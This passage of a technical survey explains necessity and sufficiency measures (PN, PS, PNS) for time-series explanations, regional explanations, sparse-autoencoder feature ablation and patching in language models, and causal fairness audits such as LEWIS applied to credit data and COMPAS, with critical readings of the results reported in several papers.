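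Changing hidden factors is the most ambitious of the remedies for unnatural replacements. If the decoder is good, every altered recording looks like a real one, and a change at one moment has plausible effects later. But step 4 compares the classifier's result for the original recording with its result for a decoded one, so any detail lost in decoding can look like an effect of the intervention. Step 5 partly corrects for this, because it compares only the pattern over time and ignores a fall in probability that is the same at every moment. It also ignores the size of the falls, so a factor that never lowers the probability by more than 0.01 can give the filter the same target as one that lowers it by 0.9.

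Ma and colleagues tested TimePNS on three synthetic datasets where they knew which points determined the label. The overall score in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected points that are correct, and recall is the share of correct points that the method selects. "Best earlier" is the best of six other methods by overall score.

| Dataset | Overall, best earlier | Overall, TimePNS | Recall, best earlier | Recall, TimePNS |
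|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqComb-MV | 0.688 | 0.746 | 0.429 | 0.316 |
| LowVar | 0.896 | 0.919 | 0.900 | 0.803 |
| FreqShapes | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.643 | 0.640 |

TimePNS had the best overall score on all three, but it missed more of the correct points than some competing methods did. This is expected of a necessity test, which gives redundant segments low scores.

The three real datasets, which cover epilepsy, finger movements and spoken words, have no such answer key. Ma and colleagues applied the keep and removal tests to them, and TimePNS did best on both tests for every dataset. They also compared the points that only TimePNS selected with those that only an earlier method, TimeX or TimeX++, selected. Removing the points unique to TimePNS usually changed the prediction more, and did so in five of the six comparisons on recordings that the classifier was confident about. In one epilepsy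 recording, each of the three methods selected half of the points, and keeping any of these halves preserved the output. Removing TimeX's half lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS.

In the comparison of unique points, however, the replacements were random draws based on the training data. Ma and colleagues' formal definition of removal draws every value separately, which turns a smooth curve into noise. The same noise affects all the methods, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the model may lose some of its confidence because of the noise. The tests would be more convincing if they were repeated with the natural-looking replacements that TimePNS already produces in training.

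### Regions of inputs and outputs

The methods so far explain one output at a time. The regional explanations of Chen and colleagues describe when a model produces a certain kind of output in general. Their method, SNRE, learns a region A of inputs and a region B of outputs, such as all probabilities above 0.8. It looks for a pair in which inputs inside A lead to outputs inside B and inputs outside A do not:

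PNS(A, B) = P(output in B | input drawn from A) × P(output not in B | input drawn from outside A)

The two probabilities are multiplied because the program draws the two inputs independently. If it draws whole inputs, as this definition implies, the score can be high for a feature that the model ignores. For example, in the collection of dog pictures, the face classifier returned "dog" for 72% of the pictures with grass and 8% of those without. These rates differ only because faces and grass tend to occur together, but with A as "grass is present", the score is 0.72 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.66.

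SNRE's training procedure avoids this mistake. It learns a mask that selects some of the features, then combines the selected features of one real input with the remaining features of a second. It compares only combinations that share the same second input. If the mask selects only grass, the combinations in each comparison all have the same face or all have none, so the output never changes and the score is 0. The boundary of A is a quadratic surface, such as an ellipse, which is flexible but has a formula that people can inspect. The program replaces the sharp edges of both regions with gradual ones so that it can adjust the regions and the mask together.

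Chen and colleagues trained small neural networks on four datasets, which cover mushrooms, loan defaults (GMSC), phishing websites and German credit applicants. They used held-out data to compare SNRE with 11 methods that learn rules and 6 methods based on necessity and sufficiency. The table gives the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS).

| Method | Mushroom | GMSC | Phishing | German Credit |
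|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule-based method | 0.966 | 0.881 | 0.893 | 0.720 |
| LENS | 0.250 | 0.454 | 0.467 | 0.507 |
| NSEG | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.597 | 0.467 |
| FANS | 0.380 | 0.538 | 0.679 | 0.546 |
| SNRE | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.950 | 0.750 |

SNRE came first on every dataset, although its lead on German Credit is about the size of the variation between runs. LENS, NSEG and FANS select features and do not produce regions, so their low scores are not a fair measure of them. Chen and colleagues had to convert each selection into a box around the features' average values, and an average means little for a category such as a mushroom's odour.

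The published PNS values are, apart from small differences, the product of two averages, PN and PS, which brings back the problem that the training procedure avoids. For grass and the face classifier, PS would be 0.4 and PN 0.6, so their product would be 0.24 although the true effect is zero. LENS's score of 0.250 on Mushroom has the same problem. Its PN is 0.482 and its PS is 0.519, so the output was about equally likely to fall in B whether the selected features were inside the box or outside it. The usual lower bound on PNS, PN + PS − 1, is 0.001 for LENS and 0.989 for SNRE.

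A high regional score is also easy to get if the region can have any shape. The set of all inputs for which the output falls in B has a PNS of 1 by definition but explains nothing. SNRE adds a region simple enough to describe, which makes it possible to compare models. In a small synthetic test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the learned regions and mask survived further training of the network. The overlap was 0.733 after cautious retraining, 0.573 after moderate retraining and 0.586 after aggressive retraining. The measure separated the cautious version from the other two but ranked those two in the wrong order.

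## Interventions on a model's internal features

Deleting a word or covering the grass shows whether a model's output depends on that part of the input, but not which of the model's internal quantities mediate the dependence. Researchers study this by changing those quantities during a run. The outcome they measure is still the model's output, not the label.

### Finding features in the activations

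A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each one. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. Each of the model's 26 layers computes an update from the lists and adds it to them, and the model predicts the next token from the final lists.

A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognize, so researchers usually look for directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all 2,304 activations, and a weighted sum of the activations gives its strength for a token. One way to find a direction is to collect prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to use the activations to distinguish the two groups. The probe's learned weights are the direction.

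A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of one layer. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list of units, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations from the few units that are active, each of which has its own direction:

activations ≈ constant + sum over the active units of (value of the unit × its direction)

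In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) used an autoencoder with 65,536 units, of which only 20 could be active for any token. Training minimizes the reconstruction error. With so few units available for each token, that error is lowest if each unit represents something that recurs in text. For example, Miller and colleagues found units for a dozen male first names and one for aquariums. Such units suit Pearl's definitions because a tester can treat a unit as absent when its value is zero.

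### Encoded is not the same as used

Decoding a feature shows that a model's activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. For example, a model that answers "Paris" to a polite question about the capital of France probably also encodes the politeness, and a probe could detect it, but the model would give the same answer to a rude question. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (Huang and Wang, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models that process both images and text can answer a question about an image incorrectly even when the information they needed can be decoded from their activations.

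To find out whether a model uses a feature, a tester has to change the feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the effects of removing three equal-sized sets of autoencoder units: those that best match a probe's direction, those to which the model is most sensitive, and random ones. The choice of outcome also matters. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) removes units and reports the proportion of items for which a probe no longer predicts the correct relation. That proportion resembles a probability of necessity (PN), but for the output of the probe, which is not part of the model.

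*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains what each kind of evidence supports, using a model's refusals as an example.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A feature predicts refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the feature changes the refusal rate | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
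| Changing the feature would have produced a refusal in one particular run | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same holds for other prompts |

They also classified 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. Roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. But they judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and some researchers may have used these verbs in a weaker sense than the one used to classify the claims.

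### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a feature during a run. For an autoencoder unit, the tester subtracts the unit's value times its direction from the activations, then runs the remaining layers. The unit's probability of necessity (PN) is the share of prompts on which the output disappears after ablation, among those where the unit was active and the output originally occurred.

Patching tests whether a feature is sufficient for an output. The tester takes prompts where both the feature and the output are absent and inserts the feature's value from another run. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the fraction of these prompts on which the output then appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also pairs patching with sufficiency and ablation with necessity.

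The survey, however, defines sufficiency as the behaviour occurring when *only* the component is active, which is closer to the keep test for inputs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applies this definition to groups of neurons, the model's individual computing units. It tests necessity by switching off the group, and sufficiency by switching off the other neurons of the same kind in the chosen layers, except for 17 that are always on. Six neurons in six layers passed both tests for the agreement between "an" and a following vowel. The group's small size matters because, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) points out, the full model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

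Ablation and patching can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the sum of two internal features is positive, and "no" otherwise. On prompt A both features are 3, so the sum is 6 and the answer is "yes". On prompt B both are −1, so the sum is −2 and the answer is "no". Patching either feature from A into B raises B's sum to 2 and changes the answer to "yes". But ablating either feature by setting it to zero leaves a sum of 3 on A and −1 on B, so the model's answers stay the same.

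*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves the general result for models that add features up in this way. Patching changes the sum by the difference between the feature's contributions on the two prompts, while ablation changes it by its contribution on one prompt. Neither amount bounds the other. Khemais concludes that patching overstates a feature's importance in such cases and ablation understates it. In Pearl's terms, the patching and ablation results are both correct. For the output "yes", PN is 0 on prompt A and PS is 1 on prompt B, so the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) over the two prompts is 0.5.

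### Counting PNS on 100 prompts

To measure PNS, a tester must run the same prompts with the feature turned on and with it turned off. Suppose an autoencoder has a unit for medical settings, and a tester wants to know whether that unit causes a model to refuse questions about drugs. She collects 100 such questions and runs each one both ways, taking the model's most probable answer each time.

1. In the "present" run, she leaves the unit alone if it is already active. Otherwise she gives it the average value that it has when active.
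2. In the "absent" run, she sets the unit to zero.
3. She counts the questions that the model refuses in the "present" run and answers in the "absent" run.

The model refuses 55 questions with the unit present and answers 65 with it absent. If the tester published only these rates, as 0.55 for sufficiency and 0.65 for necessity, a reader could work out that at least 55 + 65 − 100 = 20 questions must be in both groups, and at most 55. PNS could be anything from 0.20 to 0.55. The joint counts settle it:

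| | Answers with the unit absent | Refuses with the unit absent |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses with the unit present | 35 | 20 |
| Answers with the unit present | 30 | 15 |

PNS is 0.35, though with only 100 questions, the true value for questions of this kind could be from about 0.26 to 0.45. The 15 reversers are questions that the model refuses only when the unit is absent. A question about a lethal dose might be one, if the medical setting suggests that a nurse is asking. The unit changes the model's response to 50 of the 100 questions but raises the refusal rate by only 20 points.

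Separate ablation and patching tests on ordinary runs can give the same PNS, provided the tester also reports how many questions each test covered. Suppose that on 25 of the 100 questions the unit is active and the model refuses, and ablation removes 15 of those refusals. On another 40, the unit is inactive and the model answers, and patching turns 20 of those answers into refusals. PNS is then (15 + 20)/100 = 0.35 by Pearl's identity. The identity requires the "present" run to leave the unit unchanged when it is already active. Setting the unit to the same average value on every question would change the response to some questions where it was already active.

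Joshi, Mueller and colleagues consider counterfactual claims about a given prompt largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for an exactly specified change to a deterministic model, because a tester can rerun the model with the change. Their concern remains valid for claims about the concept the unit is thought to represent, since the rerun measures the effect of changing the unit but doesn't show whether that changed the medical setting and nothing else.

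### Removing features for single tokens

In the largest recent ablation study, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular", which makes their meaning unusually easy to check. They analysed 3.9 million features from six models and three families of autoencoders that differ in how they were trained.

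The causal test used units whose directions closely matched the model's own representation of a token. Each unit was removed on its own wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text, and the test measured the change in the token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The control for each unit was a random unit from the same autoencoder that was about as active. A layer counted as significant if removing its single-token units lowered the logits more than removing the controls did, after correction for 208 such tests.

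The effect was significant in 178 of the 208 layers. The last column below gives the share of units whose token roughly kept its rank after the ablation, meaning its rank among all tokens at most doubled, with some leeway near the top. Cho and colleagues read these ranks from the activations of the layer they had just changed.

| Model | Autoencoder family | Significant layers | Token kept its rank (%) |
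|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5 |

The Llama-3.1-8B row shows that a significant effect does not imply a high PN. Nearly every layer passed the test, but the token's rank stayed the same for almost all units. Even the larger effects are modest. In the last quarter of Gemma-2-2B's layers, removing a GemmaScope unit lowered its token's logit by 0.262 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 43%. In the first quarter, the average was 0.020, which would leave the same probability above 49%. Estimating PN would require counting how often the intervention changed the model's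 prediction.

Ablations in late layers lowered the token's logit more, while ablations in early layers caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in the layers that followed. Part of that ratio may arise because early layers have more layers after them to disrupt.

Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the autoencoder family. Their contrast between LlamaScope and the other families is weak evidence for this, because they tested LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and the others only on different models. The Gemma-3-1B results are better evidence because they compare two families on the same model. Twice as many layers were significant with BatchTopK units as with GemmaScope units. Someone who tested this model with only one of the autoencoders could easily have reached a different conclusion about whether such features matter.

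### Features shared with a chain of thought

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, may or may not reflect how the model reaches that answer. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models and four sets of reasoning questions. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought. Wang and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. They used the same autoencoder to identify the units active in each run at the point where the model gives its answer. They then removed the units active in both runs from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell.

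Averaged over layers, the fall in probability ranged from 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic problems to 0.92 for Qwen3-8B on easy science questions. The study also measures the gap between what a model encodes and what it uses. When the two runs' units matched more closely than the median, the chance of an above-median fall was 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

Removing other units did less damage, but these controls were weaker than they appear. One control drew units active in only one of the two runs. Those active only in the chain-of-thought run were already zero in the direct run, so removing them did nothing. Another control drew units active only in the direct run. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, all five models had fewer of these than of the shared units (4.2 against 13.4 on average for Llama-3.1-8B), so the control could not remove as many. On another dataset,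 OpenbookQA, removing them from Llama-3.1-8B still had more than half the effect of removing the shared units (0.147 against 0.275).

For sufficiency, Wang and colleagues replaced all the activations at the answer position with zeros, then put back only what the shared units contributed. They scored the result as:

recovery = (probability with shared units only − probability with zeros) / (original probability − probability with zeros)

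The average recovery was 1.05, compared with 0.45 for the same number of units drawn at random from those active in the direct run. The comparison is most informative for the two Qwen models, where the random units recovered only 7% to 14%. For Llama-3.1-8B, they recovered 92% to 94%, probably because about 70% of its active units were shared, so most of the randomly drawn units were shared ones.

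Recovery is not a probability, because it exceeds 1 whenever the shared units alone make the answer more likely than it was originally. If the answer's probability is 0.70 in the original run, 0.20 with zeros and 0.75 with the shared units, recovery is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the missing units had been interfering with the answer. Even a recovery of exactly 1 does not mean that the units are sufficient on every question. Suppose the answers to two questions each have a probability of 0.6 originally and 0.1 with zeros. If the shared units give 1.0 on the first question and 0.2 on the second, the average recovery is 1, even though the second answer's probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2.

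The fall in probability is closer to Pearl's measures. If the model draws its answers at random, the average fall at a given layer is the average causal effect of the shared units, which is a lower bound on their PNS. PNS is therefore at least 0.92 when the fall is 0.92, but a fall of 0.04 rules out only values below 0.04. If the model instead always gives its most probable answer, every case in the study starts with both the feature and the outcome. PNS then equals PN, and a tester can measure both by counting the questions on which ablation changes the answer.

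### Ratios and borrowed words

Many studies use "necessary" and "sufficient" for quantities that are not probabilities of causation. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) states unusually clearly that it uses neither term in its counterfactual sense. It calls features sufficient if activating them improves reasoning in a language with little training data, and necessary if suppressing them harms reasoning in a language with plenty. The two tests also use different languages, so their results cannot be combined to count the cases that pass both.

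*Characterize Then Distill* (2026) studies attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in a model that processes patients' notes. It measures necessity as the share of the model's decision margin that ablating the heads removes. A value above 1 means the decision has flipped. It measures sufficiency by copying the heads' activations into the model's run on another patient's note and calculating a recovery ratio.

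*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) defines a component as necessary if ablating it reduces the gap in log probability between a correct and an incorrect continuation to nearly zero. A model with no gap would still choose correctly about half the time, so a component that fully meets this definition could have a probability of necessity of only 0.5.

| Study | Necessity | Sufficiency |
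|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | Fall in one token's logit | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Fall in the answer's probability | Recovery ratio |
| *Characterize Then Distill* | Share of the decision margin destroyed | Recovery ratio |
| *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* | Change in a log-probability gap | Change in a log-probability gap |
| *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* | Change in the distribution of next tokens | Change in the distribution of next tokens |
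| Huang and Wang | Outcome for each example | Outcome for each example, and a joint rate |

None of the first five measures is a probability of causation. Huang and Wang's measure comes closest, because they judge necessity and sufficiency for each example and report how often both hold. This joint rate is a PNS if the two runs use the same picture and question and differ only in the concept's value. Otherwise it is the rate at which examples pass two separate tests. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) uses Pearl's definitions of all three probabilities, but applies them to the reasoning of language models rather than to features in their activations.

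These studies already run the model with a feature changed, so they could often obtain a PNS with little extra work by testing both values of the feature on the same prompts and saving each output.

### Interference

Removing one feature usually changes others, because an autoencoder has far more units than the model's activations have dimensions. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, removing a unit with a value of 10 along one also lowers the projection onto the other by 3. With 65,536 units in 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine between two directions would be about 0.02 even if they were spread as evenly as possible.

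Miller and colleagues prove a limit on the damage in a simplified model. The part of the limit that comes from changing one feature is:

½ · (strength of the features' effect on the output)² · (size of the change)² · (number of features − 1) · (average squared cosine)

Less overlap therefore guarantees less interference, although more overlap does not necessarily cause interference. The researchers trained their autoencoder with a penalty on overlap, then adjusted Gemma 2 2B to work with it. On 30 arithmetic problems about men, they tried to swap each of 12 first names for each of the others inside the model, for a total of 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the model's solution 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty. Both versions were about equally accurate at arithmetic. When the researchers replaced the unit for "Mike" with the aquarium unit, the model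 wrote about Aquaman and still calculated correctly that he writes 624 pages a year.

The improvement was less clear in the overlap between the solutions before and after the swap, which was 0.763 without a penalty, 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and 0.773 with the strongest. The remedy also changes the model, so a PNS measured this way describes the adjusted model and may not hold for the original.

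### Compensation

When a tester removes one component, others may compensate for it. Khemais cites the "Hydra effect", in which ablating an attention layer of a language model causes later layers to change their behaviour and partly offset the loss. The removed component then gets a low necessity score even if it was mainly responsible for the output in the ordinary run.

A low PN is correct when another component would have compensated for the ablated one, because the output would have remained. But it doesn't prove that the ablated component did nothing in the ordinary run. Alice's gender had a PN near zero even though it was why the bank rejected her. To measure what the component contributed in the ordinary run, a tester can hold the later components at their original values during the ablation, just as the missing credit check is held fixed in Alice's case.

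Low scores also occur without any repair. In the example with two features of 3, ablating either one alone did not change the answer, although nothing else in the model reacted. The high figures for LlamaScope units may have a similar explanation, because Cho and colleagues measured the token's rank in the same layer, before later layers could respond.

Testing components together helps in both situations. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) first removes the attention head whose loss does the most damage. It keeps that head out, removes the head whose loss adds the most damage, and repeats. It stops after ten heads, or when a removal adds less than 5% of the damage done by the first removal. This can identify backup heads that look useless when removed alone, without testing every combination.

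### Different autoencoders, different features

Miller and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds often learn substantially different features. A PNS for "unit 4,649" in one autoencoder may therefore have no counterpart in another, even though both describe the same model.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares the effects of removing a unit from one autoencoder and removing its closest match from another. Since one autoencoder may split a feature that the other keeps whole, the paper also tries replacements made from up to eight units, or from a weighted sum of all of them. If removing a replacement has the same effect, the result is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

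Groups of units may be more stable than single ones. Wang and colleagues repeated their test on Gemma-2-2B with an autoencoder four times as wide, and again with one that used fewer active units. Both times, the effects of removing the shared units correlated with the original results at above 0.8. This suggests that the same questions tend to show large effects across autoencoders, but it does not show that any particular unit would keep its score.

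A unit can also fail to respond to text containing the concept that researchers name it after. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected texts that activated a unit, had a language model write similar ones, and checked whether the unit responded to them. Of 1,347 units that looked easy to interpret, 82 (about 6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. Among the new texts that failed to activate a unit, human raters judged 79% indistinguishable from its original examples, so poor writing does not explain most of the failures. The 6% covers only the units left after the study had excluded most of its original sample, including rare units and those that depended on a longer context.

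An inactive unit does not always mean that the concept is absent. Tian and colleagues describe a known cause, in which a unit for mathematics stays off when a more specific unit for algebra is on. Removing only the mathematics unit would then have no effect on the model's answers to algebra questions, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model answers them without recognizing them as mathematics.

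## Fairness audits of decision systems

When a program helps decide who gets a loan, a job or parole, an auditor may need to know whether a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race, causes its decisions or only correlates with them. This is a question about a model's output, but the attribute belongs to a person, and a different sex or race could have changed much else about that person before the program received any data. The audit may therefore need a causal model of the world as well as the program itself.

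An attribute such as sex or race can affect a program's decision directly, if the program reads it, or through a proxy. For example, a hiring program that never reads an applicant's sex may read the length of gaps in employment, which depends partly on who looks after the children. A program can also approve one group less often without the attribute causing the difference. This happens if something else, such as the region where people's families settled, is linked both to their race and to a feature the program reads.

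Raw rates do not distinguish direct from indirect effects of an attribute such as sex. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, note that Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants in 1973, although acceptance rates within departments were about the same for both. If sex influenced which departments people applied to, it affected admissions indirectly, even if the departments treated men and women equally.

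Plaintiffs in disparate-treatment cases must show a causal connection between a protected attribute and the decision. But Barach (2026) points out in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* that audits under New York City's hiring law report selection rates and their ratios. These figures can reveal a disparity but not which decisions the attribute changed.

### How LEWIS scores an attribute

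Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, apply Pearl's measures to such decisions. Their method, LEWIS, needs records of a program's inputs and decisions and a causal diagram, but no access to the code. It compares two values of an attribute, x and x', where x is the value more favourable to the applicant. If nobody knows which is more favourable, LEWIS infers the order from the program's decisions. It then calculates three scores:

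- necessity = P(rejected if the attribute were x' | the applicant has x and was approved)
- sufficiency = P(approved if the attribute were x | the applicant has x' and was rejected)
- necessity and sufficiency = P(approved if the attribute were x, and rejected if it were x')

LEWIS's scores are PN, PS and PNS for a chosen group, which can be everyone, a subgroup such as women, or people whose records match those of one applicant. If an attribute has many values, LEWIS reports the highest score over all pairs of values. "Sufficiency" usually has a different meaning in research on group fairness. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) describes it as a criterion that balances the precision of predictions across groups.

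Galhotra and colleagues illustrate the personal scores with a loan program. The program rejected Maeve, and the purpose of the loan had a sufficiency of 28%, meaning that a loan for furniture would have had a 28% chance of approval. It approved Irrfan, whose credit history had a necessity of 53%, meaning that a worse history would have led to a 53% chance of rejection. LEWIS gives a probability even if the program is deterministic, because it estimates the answer from other people's records and because changing one attribute may change others by an unknown amount.

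LEWIS uses the causal diagram to determine which other attributes would change if one attribute changed, so it can score an attribute that the program never reads. Galhotra and colleagues mention an online shop that set prices by how far customers lived from its competitors' stores. The pricing program did not use income, but people on low incomes tended to live further away and paid more.

The diagram also determines which confounders to adjust for. Let o be the outcome, o' its absence, and c a value of the confounders. Under monotonicity (no reversers), LEWIS calculates:

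- PNS = Σ [P(o | x, c) − P(o | x', c)] · P(c)
- PN = [Σ P(o' | x', c) · P(c | x) − P(o' | x)] / P(o | x)
- PS = [Σ P(o | x, c) · P(c | x') − P(o | x')] / P(o' | x')

Each sum runs over all values of c. An invented case from Makhlouf and colleagues shows why the adjustment matters. A program decides which teachers to fire, and some suspect that it penalizes those who were given a weak class. The neighbourhood of the school affects both the strength of the class and the decision. For 1,000 teachers, their figures are:

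| Neighbourhood | Weak class | Strong class |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4 of 400 fired | 2 of 100 fired |
| High income | 25 of 100 fired | 27 of 400 fired |
| Both | 29 of 500 fired | 29 of 500 fired |

The overall rates are identical, so an audit comparing only these would find no difference. Within high-income neighbourhoods, however, a weak class raises the firing rate from 6.75% to 25%. With "fired" as the outcome and a weak class as x, the formulas give a PNS of 0.086, a PN of 0.49 and a PS of 0.15. By that estimate, about half of the fired teachers with weak classes would have kept their jobs if their classes had been strong.

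The example also violates monotonicity. In low-income neighbourhoods, a weak class lowers the rate from 2% to 1%, so at least 1% of the teachers there are reversers. Bounds calculated separately for each neighbourhood put PNS between 0.091 and 0.13, so the formula's answer is too low to be possible.

Estimating the effect of sex or race often requires no adjustment for other variables. In the diagram that Galhotra and colleagues use for data on drug consumption, for example, no other variable affects gender or ethnicity. LEWIS calculates the PNS of such an attribute for the whole population as the difference between the two groups' rates. Interpreting that difference as causal is justified only to the extent that the diagram is correct.

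A valid personal score for sex can use only the parts of an applicant's record that sex does not affect, such as age. If the adjustment formula conditions on something that sex affects, such as occupation, the score omits the influence that passes through it. The score therefore describes an average over everyone who shares the unaffected parts of the applicant's record.

### Results for sex and race

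Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on four public datasets, mostly with random forests. On German Credit, checking account status and credit history had near-perfect sufficiency, but every attribute had low necessity. They explain that applicants with good credit usually have several things in their favour, so losing one rarely reverses an approval.

The clearest result on sex comes from Adult, a dataset of about 48,000 people used to predict whether income exceeds $50,000. A neural network relied most on employment class, such as private or government work. LEWIS ranked employment class, country and sex above the other attributes because its causal diagram shows country and sex affecting employment class. For one person predicted to have a high income, LEWIS also gave sex, age and country large positive scores, whereas LIME and SHAP ranked occupation and marital status higher.

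These rankings need not conflict, because sex could affect the prediction through occupation and marital status. But the data are known to be flawed, because married people's records give household income and the dataset contains more married men than married women. A high score for sex may correctly describe what the program does but provide little information about how much men and women earn.

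Galhotra and colleagues looked for racial bias in COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Using the software's own scores, they found that additional prior or juvenile offences had a higher sufficiency for a high-risk score among Black defendants than among white ones. They take this as confirmation that COMPAS is biased.

A difference between racial groups in the score for an attribute does not show that a program uses race, because the score measures the effect of that attribute within each group. Suppose a program gives three points for being under 25 and two for having prior offences, and labels anyone with five points high-risk. Adding prior offences then changes the label only for people under 25. If 60% of the Black defendants without prior offences and 40% of the white ones are under 25, the probability of sufficiency for prior offences is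 0.6 for Black defendants and 0.4 for white defendants, although the program ignores race. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of race has to compute the score for race itself.

Nobody knows the true scores for real data, so Galhotra and colleagues could only check whether these results agreed with earlier studies and with common sense. They tested accuracy on 10,000 synthetic loan records, for which they could calculate the true scores from the equations. LEWIS's estimates were close to the true scores for every attribute. SHAP and a measure of feature importance gave age and sex scores near zero, because age and sex affected the result only through savings and the checking account.

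Galhotra and colleagues count SHAP's near-zero score for sex against it, but that score is right if the question is whether the program itself uses sex. LEWIS addresses a broader question, and in this test it had the correct causal diagram.

Another synthetic test used data that violated monotonicity by design. The violation was measured as the share of approved applicants with the less favourable value who would be rejected with the more favourable one. While this share stayed below 25%, the scores differed from the true values by less than 5%. That tolerance is specific to the simulation. For example, if half of all applicants would be approved with the less favourable value, and a quarter of those would be rejected with the more favourable one, the formula underestimates PNS by 0.125.

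### Audits that infer the diagram

Galhotra and colleagues took most of their diagrams from earlier research. Without a diagram, LEWIS assumes there is no confounding. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024) instead infer the diagram from the data, using algorithms that detect traces of causal direction. One of these, DirectLiNGAM, assumes that effects are linear and that the random variation is not normally distributed.

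The approach was tested on simulated data with eight variables by comparing the estimated PNS of seven features with the true values. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means the estimates rank the features in the right order.

| Diagram | Error, uniform noise | Rank correlation | Error, Gaussian noise | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | 0.61 | 0.191 | 0.56 |
| Inferred by DirectLiNGAM | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.361 | 0.33 |
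| Inferred, assuming that every feature affects the outcome | 0.170 | 0.61 | 0.191 | 0.59 |

When its assumptions held, DirectLiNGAM almost eliminated the error. When the noise was Gaussian, the inferred diagram was considerably worse than none.

Takahashi and colleagues then applied DirectLiNGAM to data on 14,018 business customers of Shiga Bank in Japan. A random forest used each customer's industry, capital, number of employees, sales, and total liabilities and equity to predict whether its credit rating was high or low. Industry had the highest PNS. Capital had a much higher PNS than it did without a diagram, and they consider this result more consistent with knowledge of the field.

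But they assumed in advance that industry affects all the other features and that every feature affects the rating. The first assumption helps explain why industry came first. The second is the assumption in the last row of the table, where the inferred diagram was hardly better than no diagram. The study shows that an auditor can run LEWIS without knowing the diagram, but it doesn't show that the resulting scores are right. It also includes no sensitive attribute.

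An inferred causal diagram can by itself determine the result of an audit. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) calculated intervals for several causal effects in the COMPAS data. They inferred a diagram from the data and some background assumptions, sampled many causal models that fitted both, and reported the range that contained 95% of the results. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a score above 5 out of 10. The inferred diagram has no causal path from race to the score, not even through prior offences, so they calculated the effect of race as exactly zero and classed the whole gap as spurious.

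The zero therefore came from the diagram. Rho and colleagues' introductory example has an arrow from race to criminal record, because a judge may be stricter with one race for the same act. If such an arrow belongs in the real diagram, their method could no longer fix the effect at zero. Their diagrams do contain paths for age and sex, but many of those intervals were wide. For example, the effect of sex through charges and prior offences could range from a 6-point decrease to a 17-point increase.

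### Identity terms in hate-speech classifiers

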